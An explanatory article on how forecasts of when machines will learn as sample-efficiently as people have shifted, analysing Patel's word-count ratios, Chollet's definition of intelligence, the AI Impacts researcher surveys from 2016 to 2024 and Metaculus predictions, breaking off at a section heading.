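# Forecasts of when machines will learn as efficiently as people: how they have changed and how reliable they have been

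## What human learning efficiency means and how it is forecast

People learn many skills from far less data and practice than machine learning systems need. Children acquire a first language from tens of millions of words, and a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Large language models, which are neural networks that learn to predict text, are trained on trillions of words. Sample efficiency is how little data or practice a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. Since 2016, survey organisers have asked AI researchers when machines will match people on tasks that depend on it. Forecasting platforms, modellers and individual researchers have also offered dates.

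Those dates are hard to compare because "learning as efficiently as a person" can refer to several things, and the same system can be very good at one of them and very bad at another.

### Pre-training, context and the job

*Reinforcement Learning, Fast and Slow* (Botvinick, Ritter and colleagues, 2019) defines sample efficiency as the amount of data a learning system needs to reach any chosen target level of performance. Strictly, then, a comparison of sample efficiency must hold every learner to the same target, and many popular comparisons don't.

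A forecaster could measure a language model's learning efficiency by any of three amounts. The first is the data needed for pre-training, the data-intensive stage in which the network first learns to predict text. The second is the number of examples the trained model needs in its input for in-context learning, which means picking up a new task without any change to its stored parameters. The third is the experience the model needs for continual learning, which means learning something lastingly while it works, as an employee does in the first months of a job.

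Today's language models score very differently on the three. Their pre-training takes more text than anyone could read in thousands of lifetimes, but they can learn quickly in context. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* (2024), an essay on the differences between brains and artificial networks, lists several narrow comparisons in which networks look roughly as efficient as people, including in-context learning and an experiment on learning an unknown language from a single grammar book. However, a model loses what it learned in context once the input is gone. A product can save notes and feed them back in the next session, which helps, but the model is only rereading them, and its parameters have not changed.

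Lasting change is slow because a network trained in the standard way must adjust its connections in small steps, as Botvinick and colleagues explain. Large steps overwrite what it learned earlier, a failure known as catastrophic interference. After pre-training, developers add durable skills mostly through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times and a grader rewards the successes. This provides little information per attempt, because a pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, however long the attempt was. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that the longest chains of reasoning yield under one bit per 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), though shorter attempts yield more per token.

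A model can also learn from relatively little data without matching the abilities of large models. In the BabyLM Challenge, a contest first held in 2023, researchers train language models on no more than 100 million words, about as many as a child hears. This limit makes the best entries almost necessarily efficient in pre-training. However, *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* notes that they have not shown mastery of the open-ended text generation that makes large models impressive.

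In *A critique of pure learning*, Zador (2019) points out that "learning" in neural network research means extracting structure from data and encoding it in the network's parameters, while in psychology it means a long-lasting change in behaviour that results from experience. Taken strictly, in-context learning meets neither definition. So a forecaster who says that machines will soon learn like people, but means only in-context learning, may be right and still be predicting something much weaker than most readers will suppose.

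### Counting words

The best-known recent comparison between human learning and pre-training is in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, published in June 2026 by Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster and essayist. He assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At about 15 waking hours a day, a person is awake for roughly 100,000 hours by age 18 and so takes in about 200 million words. Patel compares this with the tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens used to train the most advanced models and calls the difference "close to a million fold".

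The ratio is close to a million only at the top of his range. Ten trillion tokens divided by 200 million is 50,000. A hundred trillion gives 500,000, and reaching a million takes 200 trillion.

The number of words people learn from is also uncertain. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) uses an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. Patel's rate is higher, at about 11 million a year, which makes the efficiency gap between people and machines look smaller. *AI Learning Efficiency*, a short essay by the parent of a four-month-old, assumes an even higher rate of 100 words a minute for 12 hours a day, or about 105 million words by age four, which its author calls ludicrously high. The table extends each rate unchanged to age 18, which probably understates the lower figures, since teenagers read more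 than toddlers.

| Basis for the human figure | Words by age 18 | Ratio to 10 trillion tokens | Ratio to 200 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warstadt and colleagues, low rate | 36 million | 280,000 | 5.6 million |
| Warstadt and colleagues, high rate | 126 million | 79,000 | 1.6 million |
| Patel | 200 million | 50,000 | 1 million |
| *AI Learning Efficiency* | 473 million | 21,000 | 420,000 |

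Warstadt and colleagues themselves give a much smaller gap, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. Their estimate has children hearing fewer words than Patel's estimate does, which would widen the gap, so the difference must come from the machine side. They compare children with earlier models, which were trained on at most about a trillion words. The ratio has grown mainly because developers kept adding data, so it is a poor measure of whether learning algorithms have improved.

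Two smaller corrections apply to the machine figures. Converting tokens to words lowers them by about a quarter, because English text usually needs about four tokens for every three words. Counting repetition can raise them, because a corpus count includes each text only once, however often the model reads it. *The Limitations of Large Language Models* observes that the BabyLM organisers capped the size of the training set but not the number of passes over it. A model trained on a "child-sized" corpus may therefore have read the same 100 million words many times.

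The bigger problem is that Patel's ratio compares how much two learners took in, not how much each would need to reach the same level. A network can match an eighteen-year-old's grammar with fewer than 10 trillion words, and models trained on that many also cover case law, chemistry and dozens of languages, which no eighteen-year-old does. When researchers fix a target, the answer depends on which one they choose. On the BabyLM tests, the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input*, a paper on simulating infants' language learning, likewise puts the best small-data models close to human grammatical competence. But even the strongest BabyLM entries failed to produce and understand basic questions, which children manage by the age of two. A factor of 50,000 or a million is therefore a fair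 description of the difference in data, but only loose evidence about efficiency.

### Evolution, the senses and earlier learning

The standard objection to any such ratio is that people do not start from nothing, because billions of years of evolution served as their pre-training.

Patel answers that the genome is too small to hold a pre-trained network. He gives its size as 3 gigabytes, of which 1 or 2% codes for proteins, compared with terabytes for a leading model. The correct size is about 0.75 gigabytes, because the human genome has about three billion base pairs and each is one of four letters, which takes two bits to store. The sequence takes up 3 gigabytes only in a text file that uses a whole byte for each letter. The correction strengthens Patel's argument, since the genome is a quarter of the size he gives. Using his figure of 100 trillion synapses in the brain, the genome has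 room for about one bit per 17,000 connections.

So evolution cannot have handed down a finished set of connection strengths, but it could still have handed down a lot. Zador accepts that the brain's wiring is far too complex for the genome to specify. He argues that the genome instead passes compressed wiring rules through a "genomic bottleneck", and that these rules are good enough to make later learning very fast and some learning unnecessary. For example, a colt walks within hours of birth, and deer mice reared by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* turns this idea into an algorithm with an outer loop for evolution and an inner loop for lifetime learning, linked by a channel that carries little information.

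Patel's account is similar. He thinks evolution supplied something like the right hyperparameters (the settings that govern how a network learns) and the right loss functions (the measures of error it learns to reduce), while the equivalent of parameter training still happens within a lifetime. People still disagree about how much a few hundred megabytes of good settings can contribute to learning, and nobody has measured that.

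His other reply is stronger. If the trillions of tokens in pre-training only catch the model up with evolution, it should then need about as much training as an educated adult to learn a new skill. Patel says it needs far more. An educated person doesn't need a hundred professors to learn a new programming language, while AI companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples and grading rubrics, and then have the model attempt each task hundreds or thousands of times. His evidence is the job listings and revenue of the firms that sell such data. This is suggestive, but it doesn't measure how a model's performance improves with more training. Companies may buy this much data because they want a skill to be dependable across millions of users, which is a higher target than a beginner's competence.

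Another objection is that counting only words leaves out most of what people learn from, because children also see, hear and touch the world. Patel grants that sensory input might amount to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. With 10 to 200 billion tokens on the human side, the ratio falls to somewhere between 50 and 20,000. But he argues that the extra input is not what makes people intelligent, since blind and deaf people have the same general intelligence as everyone else. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* makes the same argument and adds that raw sensory data is extremely redundant, since someone sitting in front of a screen receives an enormous stream of nearly identical images. This seems right as far as it goes, but a blind child still hears, moves and handles things. The cases therefore show that no single sense is indispensable, which is weaker than showing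 that words alone would be enough.

Learning from earlier in a person's life raises the same difficulty. Patel's teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, but by sixteen has also spent close to 90,000 waking hours watching things move and steering a body around them. Counting those hours raises the human figure by a factor of more than 4,000. Patel says that even with them included, Waymo and Tesla have needed three or four orders of magnitude more data for their self-driving systems. That would mean at least 90 million hours of driving, and he gives no totals for either company to support it.

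Botvinick and colleagues treat this dependence on earlier experience as a general principle: slow learning is what makes fast learning possible. Their example is an old experiment by the psychologist Harry Harlow. He gave monkeys two unfamiliar objects, one with food beneath it, for six rounds, then replaced them with a new pair, and so on through many pairs. In the end the monkeys could tell from a single try which object of a new pair hid the food. Someone who saw only that last session would have called them astonishingly efficient learners. The pairs that came before are part of the cost, and any fair comparison has to say whether it is counting them. (Patel also rejects the idea that larger models will close the gap by themselves, on the strength of published scaling laws.)

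### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed a way to handle these objections seven years before Patel wrote. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) defines a system's intelligence as its "skill-acquisition efficiency" over some range of tasks, relative to the knowledge built into it, its experience, and how far the tasks depart from that experience. If two systems begin with similar built-in knowledge and get similar practice on tasks nobody told them about in advance, the one that ends up more skilled is the more intelligent.

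These controls are needed because skill alone is weak evidence of general ability. Chollet writes that an engineer with unlimited data or unlimited hand-coded knowledge can reach any level of performance at a task. A person who plays chess well must have used general ability to learn it, since no one is born knowing chess, but we can't infer the same of a chess program.

Controlling for prior knowledge requires a list of what people are born knowing, and Chollet takes his from developmental psychology. It consists of the knowledge that the world contains solid, persistent objects and that some of them are agents with goals, along with a grasp of small numbers and basic geometry. A fair test should assume only this knowledge, so it cannot use language or even a learned symbol such as an arrow. Chollet followed this principle in building the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, a set of visual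 puzzles that later led to the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark of 2026.

Chollet's distinction between innate knowledge about the world and innate ways of learning bears directly on the evolution objection. He argues that comparisons should control only for the knowledge, because the ways of learning are part of the intelligence being measured. If Patel is right that evolution gave people good settings and good error signals, then on Chollet's scheme these count as part of human learning efficiency, and a comparison with machines should not adjust for them. Chollet concedes that the boundary between knowledge and ways of learning is blurry. He also argues that evolution passes too little information into the genome to have encoded much specifically human knowledge there, which fits the arithmetic above.

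Chollet does not present this as the only correct definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a discussion of his paper in dialogue form, expresses doubt that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to efficient skill acquisition, but accepts that such efficiency is one manifestation of it. His proposal is useful for forecasting because it requires a forecast of human learning efficiency to specify the tasks and the learner's prior knowledge.

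### How a date forecast works

Any forecast of a date is based on a curve that gives, for each future year, the probability that the event will have happened by then. Forecasters report points on that curve in two ways. They can give the years by which the event reaches set probabilities, typically 10%, 50% and 90%, or they can give the probability that it will have happened by a set year, such as a 20% chance by 2035. Headlines quote the year at 50%, which is called the median date.

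A hypothetical forecaster might give a 10% chance that machines will learn as efficiently as people by 2030, a 50% chance by 2045 and a 90% chance by 2090. Technology forecasts typically have a long stretch after the median, because an event can happen much later than expected but cannot happen before today. A forecaster who thinks there is a 15% chance that the event will never happen has no 90% year.

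If 2030 arrives without the event and our forecaster has learned nothing else, they must drop the 10% probability they gave to the years up to 2030 and rescale the rest. The chance of the event by 2045 is now 0.40 / 0.90, or 44%, so 2045 is no longer the median. If the original curve rises evenly between 2045 and 2090, the new median is around 2051, six years later, even though the forecaster hasn't changed their mind. Drift is the number of years the median moves between two forecasts of the same event. Some drift to later dates is expected as time passes without the event. Drift to earlier dates is more informative, since it requires news, a change of method or a different set of forecasters.

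A probability for a single year gives little information about a forecaster's median date. Bouchard (2025), in *AGI by 2032 is extremely unlikely*, puts the chance of artificial general intelligence within seven years at significantly less than 0.1%, which is compatible with a median of 2060 or of 2300. Even a good forecaster's median dates should pass without the predicted event about half the time, so one such case is not in itself an error, and judging forecasters requires many events.

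A forecast also needs resolution criteria, the written rules that decide whether an event has happened. Some forecast questions limit the data or practice a machine may use, for instance by requiring it to play an Atari game well after 20 minutes of play. These learning-efficiency milestones are the most direct evidence of what people expect, but their rules can also be incomplete. If the rules do not say whether the machine may practise on other games beforehand, two forecasters who otherwise agree can give dates decades apart because they interpret the question differently.

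### Why AGI dates are not learning dates

Forecasts of AGI are far more common than forecasts of efficient learning, but whether they can be used as a substitute depends on how AGI is defined. Bouchard requires AGI to have at least human data efficiency, so if a person can learn something from one example, the machine must be able to as well. AGI in this sense cannot arrive before efficient learning of the same breadth, so the probability of AGI by any year is a lower bound on the probability of efficient learning by that year. The probability of efficient learning could be higher because Bouchard also requires human reliability, adaptability and creativity, which a machine that learns efficiently could still lack.

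Other definitions do not set even a minimum for learning efficiency. The AI Impacts surveys ask researchers about high-level machine intelligence, meaning unaided machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The definition does not specify how the machines acquire their skill. Patel explains why inefficient learning might still be profitable. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would be unemployable, but the cost of training a model this way can be spread over billions of sessions. Respondents who take "every task" to include picking up an unfamiliar job from a week of instruction will think efficient learning is necessary, while those who picture a fixed list of occupations may not.

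The order of events could even be the reverse of what Bouchard's definition requires. Patel says AI companies plan to automate AI research first, using models that learn inefficiently, and then have the automated researchers work on sample efficiency. Someone who believes in that plan could give an early date for AGI, defined by automated work, and a later one for human-like learning. Someone who thinks the plan will fail because the models learn too inefficiently would put both dates far off.

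## Surveys of AI researchers, 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016. Grace and her co-authors ask when machines will outdo people at everything, and also ask about several dozen narrow tasks, some of which limit how much data or practice the machine may use. The wording has hardly changed between rounds, so the surveys provide an unusually long record of researchers' expectations about efficient learning.

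Researchers expect general AI much sooner than they did in 2016. But their forecasts for most of the learning-efficiency milestones moved later between 2016 and 2022, and changed little in the year after ChatGPT's release.

### Who answered

| Survey | Whom the organisers invited | Respondents | Response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 352 | 21% |
| June to August 2022 | Half of the 2021 authors at NeurIPS and ICML | 738 | 17% |
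| October 2023 | 2022 authors at six venues | 2,778 | 15% |
| December 2024 | 2023 authors at six venues | 2,052 (1,580 analysed) | 10% |

Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe the 2022 and 2023 surveys in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025). In 2022 they invited a random half of the researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, because another survey team was using the other half. In 2023 they added three more conferences and a journal. They also paid respondents $50 each, because a paid group in a pilot had replied much more often than an unpaid one.

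AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the latest round, which was published only in September 2026. According to Portfolio's Hungarian news article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the organisers sent 19,874 invitations and then removed respondents they had invited by mistake. Because the answers date from December 2024, they don't show how researchers reacted to the models of 2025 and 2026.

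A response rate of 10 or 15% is normal for a mailing of this size, but it can skew the results if the people who reply think differently from those who don't. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, an April 2026 review of the field, warns that such surveys may over-represent researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential. Grace and colleagues checked for differences in 2023 by comparing public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the others, and authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely as average to reply. Most of the characteristics they compared had no significant association with the date a respondent gave for general AI.

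Only 7.6% of respondents said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when machines would reach that level, so enthusiasts probably did not dominate the survey. But most of the answers therefore came from people without a carefully worked-out view, and such answers can depend heavily on the wording of the question.

The shortage of respondents from the leading AI companies is probably a larger gap. According to Portfolio, the organisers think the 2024 sample underrepresents these researchers because their employers publish less and less at the venues the organisers use to find participants. These researchers are also the most likely to know of unpublished progress in learning from less data.

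### From three answers to one date

Each respondent gives only three points on the curve described earlier. Half estimate how many years it will take for the probability to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, which the organisers call the fixed-probabilities framing. The other half give the probability for three set periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, which is the fixed-years framing. Each person keeps the same framing throughout.

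The milestone is reached when a task becomes feasible, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could carry it out in less than a year if it chose to. A forecast of 2027 could therefore be right even if nobody had demonstrated the task by the end of that year.

Grace and colleagues fit a gamma distribution to each person's three points to get a full curve. Gamma distributions are a family of curves for waiting times, with density proportional to t^(k−1) · e^(−t/θ), where t is the number of years from now. The scale θ stretches the curve along the time axis, and the shape k sets its form. If k is 1, the chance that the event happens in a given year, assuming it hasn't happened yet, stays constant. If k is greater than 1, that chance starts low and rises. Because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, it usually passes near the three points rather than exactly through them.

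They then average the curves by taking the mean of everyone's fitted probabilities for each future year. The published date is the year in which that mean reaches 50%. This is different from taking the median of the respondents' own 50% dates.

In an invented example, two researchers give a milestone a 50% chance within 5 years, a third gives it a 50% chance within 60, and each curve has k equal to 1. The median answer is 5 years, but the averaged curve reaches 50% only after about 8.7 years, because at 5 years the first two researchers' curves are at 50% and the third's is at about 6%. A minority with very late dates can therefore make the fitted date much later without changing the median answer.

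Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging involve judgement calls. One is how to treat people who answer "never". A gamma curve always approaches 100% eventually, so it cannot represent someone who thinks the event may never happen. In 2022 the organisers replaced such answers with the latest year that any other respondent gave. In 2023 they used 100 million years instead, and they report that the exact number made little difference to that year's results.

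The surveyors also had to discard answers that made no sense. In 2023, 206 people gave lower probabilities for later dates, which is impossible because an event that has happened by one date has also happened by any later date. This removed only 555 of about 17,800 answers, but some AI researchers evidently found the format confusing.

### Six milestones that limit data or practice

Six of the tasks in the surveys require learning from little data. Neither AI Impacts nor the writer Scott Alexander, whose tables of the results appear below, treats them as a group, and another reader might choose a different set.

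Two of the milestones concern computer games. In the Atari milestone, a machine must beat human novices at half of all Atari games with "only 20 minutes of training play time" and no knowledge specific to the game. For comparison, the organisers told respondents that the original Atari-playing network had beaten professional game testers on 47% of games, but only after hundreds of hours of play. In the random-game milestone, a machine must play a randomly chosen computer game about as well as a novice after less than ten minutes of play.

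The Go milestone sets a much higher target. The machine must defeat the best players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played". According to the question, DeepMind's program AlphaGo had probably played 100 million games against itself, while the champion Lee Sedol had played perhaps 50,000. To meet the milestone, a program would have to train on about one two-thousandth as many games as AlphaGo did.

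Two more milestones involve images. In one, the machine gets "only one labeled image of a new object" and must then recognise that object in real scenes as well as a typical person can. The organisers' example is a single picture of a platypus followed by photographs of platypuses in the wild. In the other, the machine must sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes after training on a similar labelled collection with different classes.

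The last milestone is for a machine to translate a text from a newly discovered, difficult language into English as well as a team of human experts would, using one other document that is available in both languages. Respondents are to assume that every word in the text also appears in the bilingual document.

These questions limit new experience much more clearly than earlier experience. The random-game question allows training on other games, and the single-image question allows training on labelled pictures of other objects. The Atari question forbids knowledge specific to the game, but leaves unclear whether a system may practise on other Atari games or read about video games in general. The Go question counts games played and leaves out everything a program might learn from books about Go. Few respondents would have worried about this in 2016, since a game-playing network normally started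 from nothing. For a language model trained on much of the public internet, the result could depend on how these rules are interpreted.

Alexander's essay *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median answers from the 2016 and 2022 surveys. The table gives the dates from the essay for the six milestones, how far each date moved between the two surveys, and how many years respondents expected to wait.

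| Milestone | 2016 median | 2022 median | Drift (years) | Wait in 2016 | Wait in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes | 2021 | 2027 | +6 | 5 | 5 |
| Match a novice at a random game within ten minutes | 2026 | 2032 | +6 | 10 | 10 |
| Beat the best Go players with a human's number of games | 2024.5 | 2032 | +7.5 | 8.5 | 10 |
| Recognise an object seen once | 2024 | 2027 | +3 | 8 | 5 |
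| Group objects from unseen classes | 2020.5 | 2025 | +4.5 | 4.5 | 3 |
| Translate a new language from one bilingual document | 2036 | 2032 | −4 | 20 | 10 |

The first five dates all moved later, with a median drift of 6 years. Adding the translation task lowers the median to 5.25 years. For all 32 milestones in the two surveys, Alexander calculates a median drift of 3 years. The median for the 26 milestones outside this group of six is 2 years.

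In 2022 a typical respondent thought the 20-minute Atari milestone was five years away, the same as in 2016. For the random game, the typical forecast was ten years both times. Judging from these two milestones alone, efficient learning was no closer after six years of deep learning.

The limits on data may well explain part of this, because much of AI's progress in those years came from training on more data, which does not help with a task whose rules restrict the data. But the same table contains reasons to be careful about this explanation.

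How far a forecast drifted depended strongly on how distant the milestone looked in 2016. Only four of the 32 milestones had a 2016 median later than 2026: the translation task, publishable mathematics, the Putnam mathematics competition and a bestselling novel. All four moved earlier, by between 4 and 29 years. Of the 28 that looked ten years away or less, 27 moved later. The translation task therefore followed the same pattern as the other distant milestones, and its earlier date need not reflect new optimism about learning from a single document. Without the four distant milestones, the five remaining learning milestones have a median drift of 6 years and the other 23 have a median of 3. The difference remains, but five milestones is a small sample, and some tasks with no limit on practice also moved much later. The date for winning the World Series of Poker moved back by 8 years and the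 date for a robot winning a five-kilometre race by 6.

The median drift also depends on which milestones are counted. Learning to translate speech from subtitled films, mastering all Atari games without game-specific knowledge, and learning to sort lists longer than any in training could also be included. These tasks test generalisation or learning from unusual material, but none of them tightly limits data or practice. Adding all three lowers the median drift to 4.5 years.

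Finally, the medians are coarse, because respondents evidently prefer round numbers. Fifteen of the 32 dates in the 2016 list are exactly 2026, ten years after the survey. In 2022, sixteen are exactly 2027 and six are exactly 2032, five and ten years ahead. A median of round numbers can stay the same while opinion shifts, then jump by several years when a few respondents change their answer from ten years to five.

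Each task also had few respondents. In 2023 each person received four tasks. If the same was true in earlier rounds, 352 respondents and 32 tasks would give about 44 answers per task in 2016, and 738 respondents would give about 92 in 2022. Half of those people had the fixed-years framing and never named a 50% year, so the 2016 date for the Atari milestone may be based on answers from about two dozen people. A 6-year drift in one milestone is weak evidence by itself, but the agreement among the five milestones gives it some weight.

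### The year after ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, and many researchers changed their minds about general AI. If they had also come to think that machines were learning more like people, their forecasts for the learning milestones should have moved to earlier dates as well.

Across the 32 tasks that appeared in both rounds, Grace and colleagues found that 21 fitted dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, for an average shift of one year earlier. They plot the 2023 dates for individual milestones but don't print the years. Their chart of all the forecasts shows all six learning milestones reaching a 50% chance by 2033. The earliest is grouping unseen classes, and the latest is beating the best Go players after training on only as many games as a human plays. They single out the 20-minute Atari task as one that would imply "substantial progress in sample-efficiency".

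The Atari and grouping milestones were among the 11 that moved later, judging by the ranking of changes in another of their charts. The other four learning milestones moved earlier.

A statistical test in the appendix estimates the size of these moves. It compares only people given the fixed-probabilities framing, and it uses trimmed means, which are averages that leave out the most extreme answers. From 2022 to 2023, the expected wait fell by 2.5 years for translation from one document, 2.4 for the random game, 1.6 for the Atari games, 1.6 for Go, 1.2 for the object seen once and 0.2 for grouping. The wait for a fixed date shortens by about a year between surveys a year apart, so the forecast dates themselves moved by about a year and a half at most.

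None of the six changes was statistically significant. Of the other 26 tasks, seven had changes that were significant at the usual 5% level, where chance alone would produce one or two. Five of the seven concern language: transcribing speech, translating speech with the help of subtitled films, answering open-ended questions, answering questions with no settled answer, and writing a bestseller. The other two are making a video of a scene from a new angle and the five-kilometre race. This fits the idea that ChatGPT impressed researchers with what a trained model could write but did much less to change their view of how much training a model needs.

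This reading is reasonable, but the test is too weak to establish it. For the random game, the confidence interval runs from a wait 1.5 years longer to one 6.3 years shorter, so it doesn't rule out a real change of several years. The question about general AI went to many more people, so a change of the same size would have been easier to detect.

Grace and colleagues also compare the later rounds with 2016. Of the fitted dates for 18 tasks that they say appeared in that survey, 15 (83%) had moved later and 3 had moved earlier. Alexander lists 32 tasks for 2016, so their comparison seems to cover only part of the original set. His medians show a similar pattern, with 27 of the 32 dates (84%) moving later between 2016 and 2022. Curve fitting therefore did not cause the shift to later dates, and the modest move to earlier dates in 2023 did not reverse it.

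Whether any of the six has since been met is a matter for the experiments on learning speed.

### General AI moved the other way

Most headlines about these surveys are about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). Respondents forecasting HLMI are told to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science continues without major disruption. Another group forecasts the full automation of labour, the point at which machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

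| Survey | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of HLMI | Wait to the 50% date | 50% chance of full automation of labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2025 | 2061 | 45 years | 2138 |
| 2022 | 2029 | 2060 | 38 years | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2027 | 2047 | 24 years | 2116 |
| 2024 | – | 2042 | 18 years | 2098 |

The figures up to 2023 come from Grace and colleagues, and those for 2024 come from Portfolio. Some accounts, including Portfolio's, give the 2022 date as 2059. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, an early summary of that survey, also gives 2059 and describes the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016. On these figures, the expected wait did fall by eight years, from 45 to 37, but the expected date moved only two years earlier because six years had passed between the surveys.

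Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast HLMI date barely changed, while five of the six learning milestones moved later by 3 to 7.5 years. Over the following year, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier, but the learning milestones shifted by only about a year in either direction. Using the HLMI date as a proxy for forecasts of efficient learning would therefore have been misleading in both periods.

The HLMI definition sets no limit on data, so a respondent impressed by ChatGPT could move their HLMI forecast earlier without changing their forecast for the 20-minute Atari milestone. The surveys do not collect respondents' reasons, so we cannot tell from them how many thought this way.

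In 2016 researchers gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and in 2023 they gave it a 10% chance by 2027. The 10% date thus moved two years later, while the 50% date moved 14 years earlier, reducing the gap between them from 36 years to 20. The 10% date was still closer to the time of the survey in 2023, at four years away compared with nine in 2016.

In 2023 respondents also expected all six learning milestones at least 14 years before HLMI, as they would if they saw these tasks as steps toward it. But each task is narrow. A program that learns Go from 50,000 games might still need a huge amount of data to learn bookkeeping, so even a firm date for all six would not be a date for human learning efficiency in general.

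### What the wording does to the dates

The best-known problem with these surveys is in the table's full-automation column. The expected date for automating every occupation is decades after the date when machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, although it is hard to see which occupation would then remain out of reach. The gap between the two dates was 77 years in the 2016 survey, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in 2024.

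Grace and colleagues say they do not know the cause, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the HLMI question includes the assumption that science will continue without major disruption. Before the automation question, respondents estimate when the jobs of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers will be automated, and then name an occupation they think will be among the last to be automated. Having just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate, they may well give a later date for automating all of them.

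The surveys also include a rough check on these forecasts. Respondents reported how long they had worked in their area of AI and estimated what fraction of the distance to human-level performance the area had covered in that time. An area that had covered a quarter of the distance in five years would need 15 more at the same pace. The median projection in 2023 was 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years that respondents gave for HLMI than to the 93 they gave for full automation. This slightly favours the HLMI date, but reaching human level in one specialty is a much smaller achievement than reaching it in everything.

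Forecasts, including those for the learning milestones, also differ greatly depending on whether respondents name the year when an event reaches a set probability or give its probability by a set year. In 2023, the 50% point for HLMI was 17 years away when respondents named the year and 34 years away when they gave probabilities for set years. Asking about set years also produced later dates in 2016 and 2022. Alexander gives an example from the 2016 survey, in which researchers named 2020 as the year when AI would have a 50% chance of classifying images, but also gave a 50% chance when asked about 2026. His table of medians appears to use the dates that respondents named, so it probably shows the learning milestones earlier than an average of both framings would.

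Two ways of asking the same question produced answers 17 years apart, a larger gap than the 13-year change that made the 2023 survey famous, but the change is still meaningful. The organisers used the same two framings in each round and assigned them at random in equal numbers, so any consistent bias largely cancels out when we compare rounds. In 2023, even the group given the framing that produces later forecasts expected a shorter wait, 34 years, than both groups combined had in 2022. Among people given the fixed-probabilities framing, the expected wait fell by 12.5 years. The surveys are therefore much better evidence about the direction of change than about when anything will happen.

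### Different people each time

Measuring change by subtracting one round from another also assumes that similar people answered both. Alexander counts only 45 repeat respondents among about 740 in 2022, or 6%. The field was growing quickly, so the apparent change in researchers' views may be partly due to newcomers with different views replacing earlier respondents.

The wider choice of venues in 2023 seems to have had little effect on the forecasts. Grace and colleagues compared respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML with those who had published only at the four added venues. The two groups' HLMI dates differed by about three months, and their dates for each of the six learning milestones differed by less than half a year.

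Where respondents studied makes more difference. Those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI about 11 years earlier than everyone else, so a rise of 10 percentage points in their share of the sample would bring the average date forward by about one year. Their share would have to rise by more than 100 points to produce the whole 13-year change between 2022 and 2023, which is impossible. The five-year change between 2023 and 2024 would need a rise of about 45 points, which is hardly more plausible. A shift in who answered is a more serious alternative explanation for the changes in the learning milestones, because those changes are only a few years and the groups are small.

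The cleanest way to deal with this is to survey the same people twice. Baobao Zhang and colleagues did so in late 2019, when they went back to people who had answered in 2016. They also wrote to 2,652 researchers who had published at NeurIPS or ICML in 2018, and 524 took part. They published the survey in 2022 as *Forecasting AI Progress*.

The new respondents gave a 50% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060. This agrees with the AI Impacts rounds before and after, though the definition was slightly easier to meet because it required almost all human tasks rather than every one. Those who answered again moved their 50% date from 2062 to 2076, but the panel was small and the shift was not statistically significant.

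In 2019, Zhang and colleagues found the opposite tendency for near-term milestones, several of which researchers expected sooner than respondents had in 2016. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, respondents forecast most milestones for later dates than in 2016. Researchers may have grown more hopeful up to 2019, then less so as dates passed and the tasks remained undone. But each survey asked a fairly small number of people about any one task, and the surveys mostly reached different people, so the reversal could also be noise.

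## Forecasting platforms and expert panels

A forecasting platform can keep one question open for years and let forecasters update their answers at any time, whereas surveys of researchers come a year or more apart and reach mostly different people. The best-known platform for AI questions is Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast thousands of events and earn points for accuracy. One of its most popular AI questions has been open since January 2020 and includes a test of how quickly a machine learns a video game.

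### How Metaculus combines forecasts

On a date question, each forecaster uses sliders to spread probability over future dates. The site merges these forecasts into a Community Prediction and shows its median date, along with the dates by which the probability reaches 25% and 75%. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* calls the Community Prediction a "wisdom of crowds" figure that draws on all the site's forecasters, and ranks it as less accurate than the site's paid professionals. In 2023, Alexander wrote about another figure, the Metaculus Prediction, which gives more weight to people who have been right more often. The dates since 2025 below are Community Predictions, but the earlier dates Alexander reported may not be.

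Forecasters don't have to update their forecasts, so some of those behind a median may be old. New people also keep joining. Between February and July 2025, the number of forecasters on the 2020 question rose from 1,523 to 1,663, and the median date moved earlier by more than five months. The published figures don't show whether existing forecasters changed their minds or the newcomers expected an earlier date.

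### Four tests in one question

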